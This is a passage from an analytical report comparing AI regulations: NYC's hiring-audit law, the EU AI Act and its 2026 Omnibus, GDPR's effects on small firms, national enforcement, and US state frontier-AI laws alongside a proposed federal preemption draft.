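The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

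For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search for these audits at 391 employers. Only 18, fewer than 5%, had posted one.

Much of the explanation lies in how the city defines a covered tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. Two employers might buy the same tool for scoring CVs. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and a work test 30% each. The other gives the interview 40%, and the score and the work test 30% each. Only the first employer needs an audit, although the tool gives each applicant the same score at both.

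Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, a discretion that *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes as "unfettered". When an employer has posted no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it uses no such tool, gives the tool too little weight to be covered, or is breaking the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this ambiguity, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*. Nobody therefore knows how many of the other 373 employers are breaking the law.

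Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and had found 116 audits, published in 44 reports, by early November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, though not all such software meets the city's definition.

The published audits probably don't represent hiring tools in general, because an employer whose tool does badly has a reason to give it slightly less weight in hiring decisions and publish nothing. The results that were published look good, with 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the earlier study above 0.8, according to Gerchick and colleagues.

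Missing data can also hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool selected 40 of them. If they were all women, the rate for women would be 220 out of 600, and the ratio would fall to 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often push a tool's ratio below 0.8 in this way.

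They also criticize measures that don't match how employers use the tools. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% learns little from that comparison, because two groups can score above the median at the same rate but reach the top 5% at very different rates.

Weak enforcement is also part of the explanation. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. DLA Piper reports that the agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's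 recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These interviews and demonstrations could reveal how much weight an employer gives a score, which cannot be learned from a published audit.

Local Law 144 imposes a single duty, an audit, and whether it applies depends on how much weight an employer gives a tool's score. This trigger makes sense in theory because that weight affects how much harm a biased tool can do. But only the employer knows the weight, and the employer can easily change it, much as a developer controls its own count of training compute. The city could instead require an audit of every tool sold for hiring. That would cover some tools that hardly affect anyone's chances, but an inspector could check compliance without knowing how each employer reaches its decisions.

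### One list of duties in a bank and a device company

The EU AI Act has a single list of duties for high-risk systems. The company that develops a system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Software that rates people's creditworthiness is on the list of high-risk uses, and most AI medical devices also count as high-risk. Both industries already have demanding regulators, so the same four duties add different things:

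| Duty | Bank that builds a credit-scoring model | Maker of a device that reads scans |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Already checks for losses to the bank; must also consider harm to applicants | Already manages risks to patients; must also cover risks specific to AI |
| Data quality | Already checks that data predict defaults; must also look for bias against groups | Already needs clinical evidence; must also examine the training data |
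| Records | Mostly overlaps with existing model records | Mostly overlaps with the device's technical file, apart from automatic logs |
| Human oversight | Data-protection law already limits fully automated decisions; the system must also let staff understand and override a score | Device law already covers safe use; the design must also guard against doctors trusting the output too readily |

Banking supervisors check credit models mainly to make sure that a bank doesn't underestimate its losses. Suppose 10,000 people who would repay a loan apply for one, and 500 of them are recent immigrants with short credit histories. The model wrongly rejects 4% of the other 9,500 applicants and 30% of the immigrants. That is 380 + 150 = 530 people, an overall error rate of 5.3%. The bank loses a little interest but remains sound, so supervisors who check only its solvency might find nothing wrong. If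 they also checked for bias, they would find that the model was more than seven times as likely to reject a recent immigrant who would repay as any other applicant who would.

The AI Act is meant to spare banks duplicate work. It treats a bank that follows the financial rules on internal governance as having most of the required quality management system. The bank's financial supervisor, which already knows its models, generally enforces the AI duties too. The bank must still meet the Act's own requirements for managing risk, monitoring the system in use and reporting serious incidents. It must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it. Since 2026 it has been able to refer to its data-protection assessment where the two overlap.

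The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, wanted to go further and issued an opinion on its own initiative while the EU was amending the AI Act. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, it asked for a legal basis for supervisors to share information, so that banks would not have to report the same things repeatedly. It also proposed that simple statistical models used in credit scoring, such as logistic regression, should generally not count as high-risk.

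Logistic regression gives each fact about an applicant a weight, adds up the weighted facts to get a score, and converts the score into a probability of default:

probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

For decades, banks have used models simple enough for staff to read every weight. Staff can see, for example, that a model doubles an applicant's estimated odds of default for living in a certain district. This makes bias easier to find than in a large neural network. But a readable model can still treat people unfairly, and an exemption would remove the duty to check for this. The final amendments did not include an exemption.

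For medical devices, the AI duties apply if device law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only a narrow group of devices that makers can certify themselves may fall outside these duties. Device law already requires makers to manage risks, gather clinical evidence, keep a technical file and monitor the product after sale.

How much the AI duties repeat this work depends on the firm as well as the sector. EU legislators maintain that the duties complement the work without repeating it, because they deal with problems such as bias, unpredictable behavior and attacks on the model. But a company that has tested a skin-cancer detector thoroughly for device law already knows whether the detector misses more cancers on dark skin, so a bias check would largely repeat that test. The check would add something if the company had measured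 only average accuracy.

Under the data duty, a developer's data must reflect the particular setting in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. This could be especially useful for products like Epic's sepsis model, whose accuracy varied between hospitals. The wording is the same for every sector, but a bank and a device maker would need very different data to comply.

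### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties and changed how they fit with product law. It works mainly through two lists in Annex I of the AI Act. The AI duties apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product's own law. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and the EU instead writes similar requirements into the laws covering those products.

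The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The European Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law. Those requirements must apply by August 2028 and give a consistent level of protection. Makers of industrial robots will still have AI duties, but mostly under one law instead of two.

Medical devices stayed in Section A. The European Parliament had proposed moving them as well, according to Taylor Wessing, and the industry wanted one set of rules under device law. MedTech Europe, the device makers' association, attributes the exemption for industrial AI to "sustained pressure from Germany" in its statement *AI Act deal lands* (2026). If that is right, lobbying as well as risk helps explain the difference between the two sectors.

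DIGITALEUROPE, another industry association, estimates in *AI omnibus* (2026) that moving machinery out of Section A will save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year by ending a "double conformity assessment". That probably overstates the duplication. The AI Act already makes the AI requirements for Section A products part of the assessment under product law, so manufacturers don't have to go through two entirely separate procedures. Some of the work will also return when the Commission adds AI requirements to the machinery law.

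The figure is also a forecast, because the high-risk duties are not in force yet. Nobody has observed what they cost a bank or device maker, or whether they prevent harm.

Device makers got some relief. Assessors approved under device law can also check the AI requirements if they meet certain conditions, though they must apply for approval under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, a part that can make a product high-risk. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. A feature that dims a ventilator's screen at night would normally not count, but one that adjusts the patient's air supply still would, even if the maker called it a convenience.

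A larger change may come in 2027. By August 2 of that year, the Commission must specify which AI duties can be limited for Section A products because product law already gives equal or better protection. It may not lower the overall level of protection. The European Union thus kept one list of duties but let officials limit a duty where a sector's own law already has an equivalent. If device law's risk-management rules prove just as protective, for example, a device maker might have to follow only those rules on risk management, but would still have to meet the AI Act's data requirements. The Commission will have to compare the laws duty by duty, which is slower than exempting a whole sector but less likely to leave a gap.

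### What Europe's data-protection law did to small firms

The same duty can also burden firms in one industry differently depending on their size. If DIGITALEUROPE's €600,000 figure applied to every company, it would equal 12% of annual revenue for a firm with sales of €5 million and 0.012% for one with sales of €5 billion. Economists have looked for such effects from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies of all sizes.

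*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement, before and after the law took effect. One week afterwards, the websites' use of vendors for visitors in the EU had fallen by 15%.

An earlier version of the study, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), reports that websites were more likely to drop smaller vendors, which raised the relative concentration of the market by 17%. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of firms' percentage market shares. If five vendors have shares of 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10, the total is 2,800. If the shares become 45, 33, 8, 8 and 6, the total rises about 17%, to 3,278.

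A slow industry trend is unlikely to explain a sudden change in the week the GDPR took effect. The increase also occurred mainly among vendors that use personal data, as one would expect if the law caused it. But by the end of 2018, the changes had faded overall and lasted only among advertising vendors. A company deciding whether to stay in the market would care more about those later figures than about the first week's.

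In slides on the study, Johnson and colleagues give two reasons why a privacy law might favor large vendors. Large firms have more resources for compliance, and websites may prefer them because their products are better. When a law makes each additional vendor riskier to use, a website has a reason to keep only the best ones. Small vendors can then lose customers even if they comply fully.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found much larger effects on apps. It used data on 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps. The number of new apps also fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

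They then modeled how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, and compared the long-run results with and without the GDPR. In the model, the law reduced both app use and consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third. The loss can be that large because nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer launches also mean fewer successful apps.

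A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that the study probably overestimates how many apps left because of the GDPR, since it lacks a control group and a key variable. If a third of all apps disappeared but a fifth would have gone anyway, the law caused only about 13% of all apps to leave. The study's estimate of consumer surplus also leaves out the benefits of privacy. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* (2022), a summary of the study, notes that the law made European apps less intrusive.

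The web-vendor study applies to AI better than the app study does. A hospital choosing a diagnostic product resembles a website choosing a vendor, because both take on some legal risk from a supplier's mistakes. The hospital may therefore prefer a large supplier with a complete compliance file, even if a small company's product is as good. Many apps earn little or nothing, so their developers may withdraw them at the first extra cost, but a company that already pays for clinical evidence is less likely to withdraw its product. The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data that many apps made money from, while the AI Act's high-risk duties mostly add work.

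Both studies are more relevant to those high-risk duties, which start-ups and large companies share, than to compute thresholds, which exempt most small developers. The EU's Omnibus lets smaller firms use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which assessors must accept, and keep their quality management proportionate to their size. This lowers compliance costs, but it won't help much if buyers prefer large suppliers anyway.

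### The case for a shared minimum

Supporters of common duties can reply that separate rules for each sector also burden small firms. Suppose a start-up sells software that reads documents and ranks applications to banks, employers, schools and insurers. If each sector has its own rules, and complying with each costs €150,000, the start-up pays €600,000 to serve all four. Under common duties, it might pay €250,000 for one main file and €40,000 to adapt it to each sector, or €410,000 in total. The common duties are cheaper if the number of sectors, n, satisfies:

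250,000 + 40,000 × n < 150,000 × n

With these invented costs, that happens at three sectors or more. A start-up that sells only to hospitals would pay €290,000 instead of €150,000. This helps explain why device makers want a single law for their own sector, while a company that sells general software across the economy might prefer the AI Act's common list. The saving depends on each sector accepting the main file. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request joint technical standards for the AI duties and product laws, which would make acceptance more likely.

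A shared minimum also protects people in sectors with weak rules of their own. A bank or device maker would have to manage risks and keep records even if the AI Act didn't exist. Usually, no regulator examines CV-sorting or exam-scoring software before it is used, so the same duties would add much more there. But those sectors also lack inspectors who already know the products, and New York's experience shows how little a duty may achieve when the responsible agency rarely checks.

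The Omnibus may eventually provide better evidence than any of these comparisons. From August 2028, AI in machinery will fall under rules written into machinery law, while AI in medical devices will fall under both device law and the AI Act. Researchers will be able to compare costs, delays and accidents in the two sectors before and after that date. Robots and scanners differ in many other ways, so the most useful comparison may be among firms that make both.

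## What the same legal text does in different jurisdictions

The same legal text can have different effects in different places because each place has its own regulator, budget and courts. The GDPR, which provides the longest record of this, applies in every EU country, but each country funds and staffs its own data-protection authority.

### Ireland and the GDPR

The GDPR assigns most cross-border cases to a lead authority in the country where the company has its main European establishment. For Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn that country is Ireland, and for Amazon it is Luxembourg. Ireland has about 1% of the EU's population, yet its Data Protection Commission leads many of the largest cases. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and authorities in other affected countries then have four weeks to object. If the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on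 which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by vote.

Which country's authority handles a GDPR complaint can matter a great deal. On May 25, 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian privacy group noyb accused Google, Facebook and Instagram of forcing users to consent to the use of their data. Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions, so France's authority could handle that complaint itself. It fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months later. The Facebook and Instagram complaints went to Ireland's authority, which announced fines totaling €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints were filed.

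Part of that gap exists because France didn't have to wait for other countries' objections. But Ireland can be slow even when nobody objects. A French group complained about LinkedIn in May 2018, and the Irish authority fined the company €310 million in October 2024, more than six years later. No other authority had objected to its draft.

National authorities also interpret the text differently. In several cases, Ireland proposed a small fine or none, and the Board's decision led to a much larger one:

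| Irish case | Fine Ireland first proposed | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, personalized advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the US (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

These cases exaggerate how much the authorities usually differ, because all of them involved a disagreement. Ireland's €530 million fine for TikTok in 2025 drew no objections. Ireland's nine fines above €200 million from 2021 to 2025 come to about €3.9 billion. That total mostly reflects where large technology companies put their European headquarters, though it makes Ireland look like the strictest country in Europe. Spain's authority has issued hundreds of mostly small fines, which are a better guide to how often an ordinary business there can expect one.

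In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on how authorities handle cross-border GDPR cases. From April 2027, an investigation should generally take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases. Authorities can settle simple cases through a quicker procedure. Under those limits, the LinkedIn investigation would have had to finish about four years sooner.

If an authority receives 30 large cases a year and can finish 20 with its current staff, its backlog grows by ten a year even if the law sets a deadline. It can meet the deadline only by hiring more people, investigating less thoroughly or opening fewer cases on its own initiative.

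### Who enforces the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office alone enforces the duties on developers of general-purpose models, including those above the compute threshold. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office's powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. A developer therefore can't get a slower or more lenient regulator by moving its European office from Paris to Dublin. But if the AI Office has too few specialists, no national authority can take over its cases.

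National authorities will enforce most of the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. They also share responsibility for the rules already in force on banned practices and on telling people they are dealing with AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The AI Office can also supervise a system when the same company developed both the system and the model inside it.

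Member states had to name their authorities by August 2, 2025, and many missed the deadline. Of those that acted, Spain set up a new AI agency, Italy gave most of the supervision to its national cybersecurity agency, and Ireland divided the work among more than a dozen existing regulators. A firm that sells a CV sorter in all three countries will have the same duties in each, but its inspectors may be AI specialists in one and network security experts in another.

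The GDPR's record suggests that such differences will affect compliance. A firm that thinks only about money will comply when

chance of a fine × size of the fine > cost of complying

Suppose two countries have the same legal text requiring a bias check, and both impose the maximum fine of €2 million on firms caught skipping it. The check costs €200,000. If the national authority catches one offender in five, the expected fine is €400,000 and the check is worth doing. If it catches one in 20, the expected fine is €100,000 and the firm saves money by breaking the law.

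The AI Act should avoid the GDPR's worst bottleneck because it has no lead authority for high-risk products. If Italy's authority finds that a Spanish firm's CV sorter breaks the rules and the firm doesn't fix it, Italy can restrict the product on its own market, but must tell the other EU countries and the Commission. If none of them objects within three months, the restriction counts as justified and the other countries must act too. An active authority can therefore partly make up for an inactive one in another country.

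It can do this only for faults in the product. Suppose the CV sorter works properly, but a Spanish employer lets it reject applicants without the human oversight the Act requires. An Italian inspector has no reason to visit that employer, so a weak Spanish authority would leave the applicants unprotected. Each country also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. A public hospital that misuses a diagnostic tool might pay a fine in one country and receive only an order in another.

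Central enforcement should make the rules for general-purpose models more consistent across countries than the GDPR has been. For high-risk uses, countries will probably differ widely at first, especially in duties that fall on employers, schools and hospitals. These are predictions, because the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Three American states with one definition

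California, New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold, the same $500 million revenue test and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The differences are in how each state applies them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describe:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
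|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| State agency | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Usual time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
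| Maximum penalty for a repeat violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections in the act | Yes | No | Yes, with monthly updates to the employee |

A developer that operates nationwide will usually work to the strictest version of each rule. If its model causes a serious incident in 2027, it will have to tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours, so California's 15-day deadline will make little difference to its engineers. California officials could still learn of the incident 12 days after their counterparts, unless the developer or another state tells them sooner. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 72 hours in Illinois begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Two companies that investigate at different speeds could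 therefore report similar incidents days apart.

A large developer that failed to report one incident could owe up to $1 million in each of the three states, or $3 million in total. For a repeat violation, the total could reach $7 million, which is less than 0.02% of a year's sales for a company with $40 billion in revenue. The Commission could fine the same company up to 3% of its revenue, or $1.2 billion, about 170 times as much. The American penalties could grow if a company broke several duties at once, but they would still matter much less to a company of that size than the publicity.

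The choice of agency may matter more over time. New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking authority under the amended RAISE Act as broad. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* reports that, under the version signed in December 2025, the new office would register developers, charge them fees and publish yearly reports on AI risks. If the office writes detailed rules about what a safety framework must contain, a framework that satisfies California's law might not satisfy New York's, even though the two statutes are worded almost identically.

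Illinois's audit requirement is the largest difference in the statutes themselves. An independent auditor will check each year whether a large developer follows its own safety framework and has adequate internal controls. State officials may not see everything the auditor finds, because the developer can remove trade secrets and security details before submitting the report, and DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly entitles officials to the full version.

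Whistleblowers' protections will depend on where they work. If an engineer in San Francisco warns the authorities about a catastrophic risk, SB 53 bars the company from retaliating. The RAISE Act contains no such protection, so a colleague in the New York office would have to rely on other laws.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency rules also have effects outside the state that passes them, since, as DLA Piper points out, anyone in the country can read what one state requires a developer to publish. A Texas resident will be able to read the summary of an Illinois audit, though Texas has no such law.

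### South Korea's threshold

South Korea set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as the three states did, but the number has a different effect there. California's threshold applies to companies with headquarters in the state, including OpenAI and Anthropic. South Korean developers have mostly trained much smaller models. LG's K-EXAONE, from around the start of 2026, has 23 billion active parameters. Even if LG had trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be:

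6 × (23 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a fiftieth of the threshold. By contrast, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three models that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. All three came from American companies. In practice, the South Korean threshold exempts domestic developers from the safety duties, and only foreign developers are likely to be covered.

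Even those companies had no safety duties when the law took effect in January 2026, because the government believed no model met the two additional conditions on advanced technology and fundamental rights. The rule may start to apply if officials decide a newer American model meets all three conditions.

South Korean officials would then have to enforce the rule against a company whose engineers, chips and records are mostly abroad. The law requires a foreign AI company to appoint a representative in South Korea if it has at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in the country. The representative gives officials someone to contact, but the maximum fine for ignoring an order to correct a violation is 30 million won (about $20,000). The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first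 year.

A large developer would hardly notice such a fine. It might still comply to protect its reputation and its sales in South Korea, and doing so would take little extra work if it had already written a safety framework for California. South Korea could therefore benefit from American enforcement, and its threshold would probably achieve much less if California and New York stopped enforcing their laws.

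### The Great American AI Act

Congress could replace the three state laws with a single federal one. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt, or override, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI, so California's rules on automated decisions about tenants and job applicants should remain in force.

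According to a document from Trahan's office, the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would owe similar duties to the federal government, with the same $500 million revenue test and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards, and the maximum penalty would be $1 million per day. The draft would also introduce audits similar to Illinois's nationwide. According to DLA Piper, large developers would hire independent auditors licensed by the federal government.

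The case for preemption is that developers shouldn't have to satisfy several regulators on the same subject. OpenAI, which would save money if it had one regulator instead of three, makes a version of this argument in *A blueprint for a federal framework*. The blueprint proposes "reverse federalism," in which states develop a common model first and Congress then adopts it for the whole country. OpenAI adds that the most important safety problems are national or international. A stolen model or an AI-assisted pathogen would not stay within Illinois, so residents of other states have an interest in how well Illinois enforces its law.

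Opponents argue that preemption would stop states from responding to new dangers. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft takes the current minimum for state laws and "turns it into a federal ceiling", Roll Call reported. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states.

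The two sides disagree less about the long run than these statements suggest. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes keeping states free of federal interference except on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. Those are most of the dangers that the three state laws cover. The group could therefore accept a federal lead on them, but only after Congress puts a strong framework into effect. Much of the dispute is over whether this draft is strong enough and whether the federal protection or the limit on states should come first.

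The arguments about duplication and experiments both depend on how much the state laws differ. As long as the three laws are nearly identical, a developer can use most of the same documents for all of them, so the extra cost is mainly separate filings, fees and contacts. But officials can learn little from comparing near-identical laws. They can learn more if the states diverge, though compliance would then cost more. Supporters of preemption can't easily claim both that the states already agree and that their laws impose a heavy burden of differing duties. Opponents have a similar problem if they praise state experiments while asking every state to copy California.

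States have so far tested what legislatures will pass more than what prevents harm. According to CSIS, mandatory outside review appeared in early versions of the RAISE Act and was removed, then was added to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed again. Illinois kept it a year later. In its review of events through June 2026, CSIS also found that a mandatory shutdown power had lost support since the veto of SB 1047. But by November, California's governor was proposing emergency shutdown powers and a cap on AI systems improving themselves, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

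It will be harder to learn whether any of these rules makes AI safer. When a state raises its minimum wage, researchers can compare employment there with employment across the border, but AI developers don't train separate models for Illinois and Ohio. If an audit leads a developer to fix a security weakness, people in every state benefit, so researchers have no unaffected state to use as a comparison. They can only compare developers' behavior before and after audits begin, while the models are changing quickly.

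State laws can still produce other kinds of useful evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 aims to make companies disclose evidence about risks and how they manage them, which Congress could use when it writes federal law. Illinois's audits would show whether enough qualified auditors exist, how long an audit takes and how often auditors find that a company has broken its own framework.

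If Congress enacted the draft in July 2027, preemption would last until July 2030 and would suspend Illinois's audit duty before it began in January 2028. Federal audits could answer some of the same questions as Illinois's audits, and for more developers. But if the federal design worked badly, no state would have tested an alternative.

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes two bills that state lawmakers introduced in December. AB 1 would require large developers to accept evaluators assigned by the state, and would let officials suspend a model's training, use or release. SB 27 would let the state limit how much computing a developer uses for frontier AI research. Newsweek reports that some of these requirements could conflict with the federal draft, which nobody had formally introduced.

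The draft's distinction between development and use would be difficult to apply to AB 1. An order to stop training a model clearly regulates development, but an order to stop offering it to Californians looks more like regulation of its use, even if officials issue both because of the same test result. Courts might have to decide which kind each order is, and until then developers wouldn't know which orders they had to obey.

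The three states' laws already include a way to reduce duplication without preemption. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a state agency can recognize a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. The state then treats a developer that chooses to follow the federal standard as having met the corresponding state duty. If that developer breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law.

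In California and New York this option covers only incident reports. In Illinois it also covers safety frameworks and audits, but only if the federal standard requires outside audits at least as rigorous as the state's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Under this approach a weak federal law would leave the Illinois duties in place, whereas the Great American AI Act would replace them for three years.

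## Whether regulators can classify uses and keep rules current

Supporters of compute thresholds expect use-based laws to be expensive to run, because firms and officials must work out each product's category. Supporters of use-based rules expect a compute threshold to become outdated faster than anyone updates it. Europe and the United States now have a few years of experience with both problems.

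### Sorting products by use

In early 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the German initiative appliedAI tested how easily people could apply the planned risk classes. For *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it tried to classify 106 AI systems from ordinary business functions under the drafts of the law. It rated 19 systems (18%) high-risk, 44 (42%) low-risk and one possibly prohibited. It could not decide on the other 42 (40%), so the share of high-risk systems could have been from 18% to 58%.

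The difficulty of classifying systems varied by business function. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were clearly high-risk, and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were clearly low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. Companies must by law look for signs of money laundering, and the drafts didn't settle whether software for this job counted as law enforcement. It was also hard to say whether software that predicts when a machine will need repair could be one of the machine's safety components, because the software often isn't part of the machine.

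The 40% figure probably overstates the difficulty under the final law. appliedAI reported that, in its discussions with EU institutions, most of the unclear cases looked likely to fall into the lower-risk class. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* also acknowledges that the descriptions of some systems lacked detail. The final Act added an exemption for systems in a listed field that pose no significant risk. This should exempt many harmless products, but someone still has to judge whether a risk is significant.

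The appliedAI Institute for Europe's follow-up, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, applied the adopted Act to 628 German AI start-ups, classifying each by its riskiest use of AI. A language model classified them first, and people with legal expertise reviewed the results. They could not classify 69 start-ups (11%). Of the other 559, 142 (25%) were high-risk, whereas the European Commission had estimated in 2021 that 5–15% of AI applications would be.

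Neither comparison is quite fair. A start-up with one clearly high-risk use counts as high-risk even if its other uses are unclear, which helps explain the fall from 40% to 11%. The start-ups also had about four uses each. If 7% of all uses were high-risk and they were spread at random, the share of start-ups with at least one would be:

1 − 0.93^4 ≈ 0.25

A start-up's uses tend to resemble each other, so the real share of high-risk uses is probably above 7%. But the result doesn't show that the Commission's estimate was wrong.

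Some of the remaining doubt comes from products whose risk level depends on how they are used. Shift-planning software may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers, but high-risk if it relies on employees' characteristics. Software that predicts repairs may be low-risk in a factory and high-risk in a wind turbine. A start-up can learn from clearer guidance that these differences matter, but it still has to find out how each customer uses its software.

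Few models raise similar doubts under a compute threshold. The two standard ways of estimating training compute differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so cases near the EU threshold are unclear only between roughly 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if models were spread evenly on a log scale from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, only about 15% of them would fall in that range. Most general-purpose models are far smaller and raise no doubt.

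### Late standards and postponed duties

Technical standards are supposed to make the high-risk duties easier to follow. A firm that follows a standard officially published by the EU is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duties. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, more than three years after the request, and the rest were still in development.

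The Commission also missed the AI Act's February 2, 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. It published a draft on May 19, eleven weeks before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin, and took comments until June 23. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) describes the draft as the most detailed indication so far of how regulators are likely to apply the rules.

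In response, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. According to its recitals, late standards and slow preparations by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks this mostly just added time. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act's main problems lie in its design. Standards written for all sectors, including ones as different as health care and law enforcement, may work in one and mean little in another. She also says too few outside assessors are qualified under both the AI Act and the relevant product laws. A firm that couldn't comply in 2026 because a standard was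 missing might still be waiting for it in December 2027.

Raposo's criticism is strongest on standards and assessors, since changing the date produces neither. But the Omnibus also changed some of the design, for example by narrowing the definition of a safety component, which was too unclear for developers to apply, according to its recitals. In 2023, appliedAI had identified that definition as a main source of doubt. Raposo also praises the Omnibus for banning AI systems made to produce sexual images of people without their consent.

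That ban is also evidence that lists of uses go out of date. The original Act didn't include it, and legislators had to amend the law to add it after such tools had spread. The ban took effect only in December 2026, more than two years after the EU published the Act.

Civil-society groups have the opposite complaint about the Omnibus. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that it delays safeguards and creates new loopholes. Until the delayed safeguards take effect, people ranked by AI systems for jobs or loans will have to rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

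The EU's rules for general-purpose models also lack official standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. Developers can follow a code of practice instead, but doing so does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that meeting official standards would.

### Colorado's replacement law

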